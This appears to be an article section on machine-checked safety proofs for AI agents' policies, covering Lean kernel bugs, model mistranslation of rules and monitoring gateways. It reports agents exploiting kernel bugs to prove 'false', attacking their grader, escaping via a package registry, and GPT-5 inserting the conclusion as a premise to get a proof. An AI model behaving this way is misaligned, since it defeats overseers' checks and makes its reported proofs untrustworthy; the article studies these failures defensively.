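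Skolem functions need separate treatment, because A1 does not mention f. Lean's library has a theorem that if for every x there is a y with a given property, then there is a function that returns such a y for every x. Applying this theorem to A1 gives f.

Bodingbauer and colleagues ran Vampire for about five to ten seconds on each of 17,603 problems from a standard library. Lean accepted 3,785 of the 3,860 proofs for problems already in clause form (98%), and 3,296 of the 3,897 proofs for general first-order formulas (85%). Most failures were timeouts after five minutes. The others came from inferences that were hard to reconstruct or not yet supported, and from bugs in the new software. Such a failure leaves the proof unchecked but doesn't show that it is wrong.

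The method has special support for only a small fraction of Vampire's inference rules and passes the rest to Duper, another prover whose proofs Lean can check. It does not yet cover many-sorted logic, which a shop would need if it put refunds and people in separate sorts to make its rules decidable.

Lean checks the proof against the rules and the constraint as they appear in the generated file, so someone still has to compare them with the originals. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from a statement in Lean. Its tool translates the statement for Vampire and converts Vampire's proof back into Lean, where the kernel checks it against the original statement. An error in Vampire or in the translation can make the attempt fail but can't produce a false theorem. When given the facts used in the known proofs, the tool proved 96,289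 of 196,083 theorems from Lean's mathematical library within ten seconds each. A shop that wrote its rules in Lean could use such a tool directly.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

The kernel can have bugs too. According to Kang and Kim, version 4.32.1 of Lean fixed a soundness bug that an OpenAI model had helped find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which AI systems had found by attacking Lean. An OpenAI agent turned one of these into two ways of proving "false", from which every statement follows. Anyone who knew of the flaw could have "proved" that an agent never issues an unapproved refund.

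How much a kernel bug matters depends on what produces the proof. If Vampire makes an ordinary mistake, the kernel would accept it only if the faulty step happened to hit a bug. But an AI model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof could learn to exploit such bugs. Kang and Kim point out that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first attacked the program that graded them.

Suggested safeguards are checking each proof again with an independent program, proving the kernel correct, or keeping it small enough for people to read. An independent checker seems the most practical for a company that relies on AI-written proofs, because a false proof would then have to get past two different programs. The company should also recheck its old proofs whenever a new version fixes a soundness bug.

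### Consistent axioms and true rules

A sound checker can accept a proof of a false statement if the axioms are wrong. Kang and Kim show that, for statements like "this program never does anything forbidden", this can't happen if the theory is consistent. Suppose a theory T proves that a program is safe, but on some input the program does something forbidden after 5,000 steps. T contains enough arithmetic to prove that this happens, so it also proves that the program is unsafe and is therefore inconsistent.

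T can't prove its own consistency, so developers have to trust that it is consistent. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions, because many proofs rely on the same few theories, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

The shop's own rules must be true of the shop as well as consistent. Promoting a bot to manager, for example, leaves A1 to A3 consistent but makes A3 false.

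### How language models mistranslate rules

Developers increasingly give a language model the policy text, often with a list of the agent's tools, and have it choose a predicate for each concept and write formulas for each sentence. A prover can't check whether those formulas mean the same as the text.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, describe typical faults in formulas that models write for Vampire. In the shop's rules, three of them could look like this:

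| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "for all" | In A2, p and r become names for one person and one refund | The rule covers nobody else |
| Two names for one predicate | A1 uses Approved, but A2 uses Approves | The prover can't combine the rules |
| Invented premise | "Only humans approve refunds" | The prover can prove G1 even if the policy doesn't guarantee it |

Before training, Qwen3-1.7B dropped a "for all" in 12% to 29% of its attempts, depending on the collection of problems. It used two names for one concept in 1% to 8%. The model is tiny by current standards, so these rates are a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

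If a fault weakens the rules, the prover may fail to prove a constraint that the real policy guarantees. That failure is a nuisance when checking a policy, but it is dangerous in a gateway that blocks only what the rules forbid. If a fault strengthens the rules or weakens the constraint, the prover can prove something that the policy doesn't guarantee.

A single wrong symbol is enough. Suppose a model writes G1 with → where it should have ∧:

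∀r (Refund(r) → ∃p (Approved(p, r) → ¬AI(p)))

This formula has a flaw that is easy to miss. It is true whenever something is not an AI, because that thing can serve as p. If the shop has a rule that refunds are not AIs, the prover can derive the formula without using A1, A2 or A3.

### Valid proofs of the wrong formulas

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models distort formulas to obtain a proof. They gave 303 reasoning problems in English to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and checked the proofs in Lean. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, it usually reported failure if it couldn't find a proof without distorting the formulas.

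Results were worse when the model had to write the formulas first and then prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added premise was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Anyone can detect such additions by comparing the formulas before and after the proof step. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its formulas, but some of them were wrong from the start.

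Mistranslations can be hard to notice. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the formulas and the proof together, and it translated "a design by Max" using a predicate for designs that Max adores. Another language model, assigned to judge the translation, missed the error. Using Vampire for the proof would prevent a model from adding premises at that stage, since Vampire starts only from the formulas it receives, but it would not correct an error already in those formulas, such as the one about Max's designs.

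### Five translations of one airline policy

Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate a full airline policy into Datalog five separate times, with several precautions. The model numbered the requirements and linked each one to at least one rule. It also translated every rule back into English without seeing the original sentence, then compared its translation with the original. It then revised the rules until they matched a language model's verdict on every decision in a set of recorded conversations.

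Each translation then controlled an agent in 15 simulated conversations, five for each of three new tasks. The agent succeeded every time with two of the translations, as it did with rules the researchers had written by hand. It succeeded 14, 13 and 10 times with the others, and only 8 times with the worst translation from an earlier version of the method.

Seven of the eight failures occurred in one task, where the rules blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. A customer may cancel if the booking is in business class (B), if it was made within the last 24 hours (H), or if it is insured (I) and the reason is covered, such as illness (R). The condition is B ∨ H ∨ (I ∧ R), leaving aside flights that the airline itself cancels. The main fault was that the translated rules required R for every cancellation.

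The recorded conversations had not exposed this fault because they contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge considered all three improper. A rule forbidding every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions equally well. The translator and the judge also used the same model, so they could share a misreading without anyone noticing. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often such faults occur, but they show that agreement with past decisions is weak evidence when those decisions don't include the relevant cases.

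### Other measurements of translation

A high rate of blocked actions is weak evidence too. Mondl and colleagues, at the company Sondera, had a model translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, the AWS language. Another team had written checks by hand for 23 of those rules. The Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs in which an agent had broken none of the 23. Mondl and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the Cedar rules cover more of the policy.

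That may be true, but the rules also blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, only one fewer than a policy forbidding all changes would have blocked. These runs were ordinary tasks without any attack. Either the agent nearly always broke some other rule or the translation was too strict, and the study's measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on the safety of agents' plans. Models usually produce formulas with correct syntax, but in open-ended domains no study reported wrong meanings in fewer than 10% of translations. In one test, models translated planning problems into a planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got the syntax right in 96.1% of its translations but the meaning right in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right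 in 34.2%.

These figures are old and don't concern first-order rules, and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty. None of these studies provides a reliable error rate for today's leading models on company policies. So a developer can't assume that a translation is correct, however good the model, and someone has to compare the formulas with the text.

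### Where the facts come from

Even if the formulas are correct, logic can't determine who is a manager, so a gateway has to look up Manager(p) somewhere, perhaps in the staff directory. If a bot uses a manager's login to approve a refund, the records will wrongly show that a manager approved it, even though the proof of G1 is correct.

The guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give for their monitor holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts it receives are accurate. Their system therefore checks login credentials itself rather than trusting what an agent says about its role. When an agent writes code, the monitor reads the security scan result directly from the scanner's output instead of relying on the agent's claim that the code passed. But if the scanner overlooks a flaw, the flawed code still satisfies the rule that all code must pass a scan.

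Missing facts can be as harmful as false ones. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text may have influenced it and it may contain confidential data. To apply this rule, the system records which earlier messages could have influenced each action. It includes every message the agent could see at the time, because omitting one could let a harmful email through, whereas including one unnecessarily at most blocks a harmless email.

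Kang and Kim leave such records aside because their kind of safety proof uses none. They focus on how the model as a whole relates to the real system. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests treated the package registry as a channel for downloading packages, but the agents could also use the real registry to send requests to other servers. A proof about the tested model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped. A shop with a gateway has to worry about both wrong records and an incomplete model.

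### Whether such proofs are worth having

One could object that a proof that leaves so much to trust is worthless, or even harmful if it makes people careless. Dantas and colleagues warn of "false assurance" when a verifier approves an unsafe plan because the formula it checked was wrong.

Kang and Kim reply that a proof moves the risk to a few known places, so developers can concentrate on the checker, the theory, the definitions and the match with the real system. Without a proof, developers must rely on tests alone to judge the endlessly many possible runs of each new program.

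Suppose a proof of G1 in the shop example uses only A1, A2 and A3 out of two hundred rules. For this guarantee, the owner needs to check only those three formulas and the constraint against the written policy, then find out whether the three rules are true in practice. These checks are limited enough for people to do, but the proof doesn't ensure that anyone does them.

Every company has its own policy, so someone has to check new definitions for each one. Kang and Kim are therefore somewhat too optimistic when they write that different proofs can share everything except the match with the deployed system.

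### Faults that a prover can help find

A prover can find signs that something went wrong, though it can't compare a formula with an English sentence. The simplest test is to try to prove both a claim and its negation, since contradictory rules entail everything. Kim and colleagues did this and found contradictory premises in seven problems from the collection they used. Mondl and colleagues run similar checks automatically and make the model try again if the rules conflict or one of them can never apply.

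It also helps to test the rules on cases with known answers, including actions that the policy should allow. For the airline, one case could be a customer with a business class booking who gives no reason for cancelling. The correct rules would permit the cancellation, but the faulty ones would not. A single test of this kind would have revealed the error, which did not show up in the recorded conversations.

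The owner can also test the guarantee by removing a rule it should depend on. Without A1, G1 should no longer follow, because a refund might then have no approver. In a shop where refunds are not AIs, the version of G1 with the wrong symbol would still follow even without A1, and the owner would see that the constraint is too weak. A program can also list predicates that occur in only one rule and in no source of facts. If A2 uses Approves while everything else uses Approved, the list will include Approves.

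For an important policy, a second model could translate the text independently, using the same list of predicates. A prover can then test whether each version implies the other, and a countermodel describes a case that the two versions treat differently. A person who knows the policy can decide which version is right. Disagreement between two solvers similarly exposed errors in the SLEEC translation. But if both models misread a sentence in the same way, the test will miss the error.

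None of these tests can detect a wrong entry in the staff directory or a payment channel that bypasses the gateway. Someone has to look for them in the running system, for instance by comparing the directory with the people who work there, or by trying to get a refund paid without approval.
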